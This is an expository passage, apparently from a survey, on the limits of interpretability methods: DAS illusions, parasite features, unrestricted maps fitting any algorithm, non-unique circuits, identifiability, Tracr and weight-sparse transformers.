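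In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They show that h₃, the correct direction in the copying network, also fails the test of removing the disconnected part. It has such a part because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the swap from 5 gives only 1.8. They also regard reversing 4% of answers as a failure to find anything, and point out that a fall in the model's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve its preference without changing its answer. They add that each direction for facts was trained and tested on a single pair of facts.

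The reply shows that the proposed test is unreliable and that some of the evidence from language models is weak, but it doesn't make the mixture of h₁ and h₂ a correct account of how the network copies. Either direction can be used to control the output, but the choice matters for understanding the mechanism. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the criticism. The published version recommends searching in the residual stream, where no other route bypasses the swap, and looking for evidence beyond the final output.

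Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the problem in a setting where the correct answer was known, by planting hidden pathways in pretrained language models. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. On a task about gender, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes worked mainly through the planted pathways. On GPT-2, a penalty that kept later activations close to their natural range reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%. Because the pathways were artificial, the experiment shows that DAS will exploit such pathways when they exist, but not how often they occur naturally.

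A false match can occur without a dormant unit. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with one direction for whether the subject is a man or a woman, and another that makes the next verb singular or plural. Suppose gender is −3 or +3 and number is −1 or +1. "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1), and the same phrase with "woman" gives (3, −1). Replacing the first phrase's component along the diagonal (1, 1) with the second's moves it to (0, 2), so the model continues with "are". The swap seems to show that gender controls the verb, though the model never uses gender that way.

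Here the model's ordinary behaviour shows the mistake, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman next to the counter". Sutter and colleagues also found such features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction doesn't require a variable to lie along a straight direction, and a network might store one in a curved form. In their 2025 paper, Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

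1. One could list all possible inputs, as one can with texts.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

In the proof, the map acts as a lookup table. Since the activations identify the input, the map can turn them into the algorithm's variable and a remainder that still identifies the input. A swap combines the variable from the source input with the remainder from the base input. If this changes the variable, no ordinary input produces the combination, so the map can assign it any unused activations, including ones that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

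Forced alignment has a similar weakness, because it matches every word of a transcript to some part of the recording, even if the speaker said something else. But a low probability can reveal that mistake, whereas an unrestricted map gets a perfect score.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia models, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm has a variable for whether the first or the second person named is the giver. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm matched models with random weights perfectly at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model with 410 million parameters. On the task with two pairs of objects, nonlinear maps scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

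These results go beyond the theorem, since the random networks couldn't do the task. The map must have supplied at least part of the algorithm. One check revealed this, because the map scored low when the test sentences used only names absent from its training data. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that one can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

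Simple explanations can be ambiguous too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is true. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a".

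They started from the circuit, running each possible part of the network alone, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations, and found 536 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total. Then they started from the algorithm. With just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match variables to neurons that passed every swap test, including matches for both algorithms.

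Many interpretations can arise because even a single neuron can be labelled in more than one way. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, a and b, so its activation is 0, 1, 1 or 2 on the four possible inputs. It computes "a or b" if activations above 0.5 count as true, but "a and b" if the threshold is 1.5. Both labels fit all the activations, and the number of possible combinations of labels multiplies across neurons.

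In experiments with other logic gates, Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from the circuit, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from the algorithm. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one by the second. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

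The counts depend on how strict the tests are. A circuit passed if it worked with everything else removed. A search for the worst combination of removals, as in VPD, might eliminate many of the 85 circuits, but Méloux and colleagues' results don't show how many.

Pretrained models have the same problem, though probably to a lesser degree. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It leaves open whether circuits of SAE latents or transcoder latents are equally ambiguous. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of chosen groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

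*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The argument is that even 40 connections have about a trillion subsets, each a possible circuit, so some very different subsets will add up to nearly the same output. If the model's answer scores clearly above the alternatives, a small difference in the sum doesn't change the answer.

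The circuit also depends on researchers' criteria for including a unit. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker. The boulder makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves his life, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, one unit can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, without the first having any overall effect on the output.

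Mueller examined a circuit that Marks and colleagues had traced for continuing numbered lists. One latent for "the next item in a sequence" had no incoming connections, because their method kept only units that changed the model's answer. When Mueller instead traced what activated this latent, the graph contained detectors for single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. Including every such influence would make the graph unreadable, so a researcher has to choose what the graph should explain.

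Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different basic quantities but give identical predictions. Several explanations of a network, like several SAE dictionaries, may be equally useful for predicting or controlling it. But two explanations that attribute an answer to different neurons can't both be complete descriptions of how the network computed it.

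### What could narrow the choice

The simplest remedy is to restrict the map. Rotations can't act as the lookup table in the theorem, and in the Pythia experiments linear maps' scores rose roughly in line with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but couldn't turn it into a formal argument for linear maps. Linear maps can still produce false matches, as the parasite features show.

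The restriction also helps only if networks store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so.

Another option is to prefer the explanation with the fewest parts. Researchers have tried this but have not proved that it leaves a single answer, and it did not in the networks Méloux and colleagues studied. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it has one more node. Jacobian SAEs and VPD apply related preferences to larger networks, also without a proof that the answer is unique.

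One could also require the same units to explain many behaviours. In speech recognition, the model of "l" had to fit every word that contained an "l", which helped locate the sound's boundaries. Méloux and colleagues tried something similar by training each network on one to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, with no clear change after that. But they still explained each gate separately, and did not test the stricter requirement that one set of units explain all the gates.

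Proofs of uniqueness exist in causal representation learning, which studies when one can recover the variables behind a set of observations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that recovering them from unlabelled data is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose a layer represents sentiment and formality as two perpendicular directions, and the two vary independently, following bell curves of the same width. The activations then form a round cloud, and any two perpendicular axes describe it equally well.

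Data from a second setting can determine which axes are correct. If sentiment varies twice as much there while formality varies as before, the new cloud of data points is stretched along the sentiment direction, which identifies both axes. The second setting doesn't help if both vary twice as much, because the cloud stays round.

Joshi and colleagues describe a method of this kind for language models, the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If its assumptions hold, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. The method can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs.

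This guarantee covers how a layer represents its inputs, but not how the network uses that representation. The two networks in the example with coloured shapes had identical activations but used them differently. Every pair of inputs produces the same difference in activations in both networks, so a method that uses only these differences must return the same units for both. Telling the networks apart takes evidence from the weights or from changes to the network itself.

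### Networks designed to be easier to explain

A method is easiest to check on a network whose mechanism researchers already know. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". It marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. Because the program specifies each variable and where it is stored, researchers can compare the units and connections a method finds with the true ones. But compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a language model.

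Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained networks simple enough for neurons to serve as units. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

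They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other node was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Removing just the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

One circuit uses 12 nodes and 9 connections to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections in all, so even this circuit is connected to the rest of the network.

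A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. With two open brackets, the average is 0.17 after 12 tokens and 0.05 after 40, so the circuit should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence for a mechanism than a good score on the inputs used to find it.

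*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of the ordinary model Pythia-70M.

For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

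Paper forms with a box for each letter make a similar trade. The boxes separate the letters in advance, so a program only has to recognise them, but people have to write more slowly and less naturally. IBM's Tangora likewise made speech recognition easier by requiring speakers to pause after each word. The comparison is imperfect because a box fixes where a letter belongs, whereas sparse weights only make a network more likely to keep concepts apart. Some neurons in Gao and colleagues' circuits still had more than one meaning.

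Training a sparse model also doesn't by itself explain models that already exist. To explain those, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at every layer. Training rewards good predictions when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through. The results are preliminary, and each bridge is itself a kind of sparse autoencoder, with the sparse model's activations as its latents. A readable circuit in the sparse model therefore explains the ordinary one only if both compute the answer in the same way.
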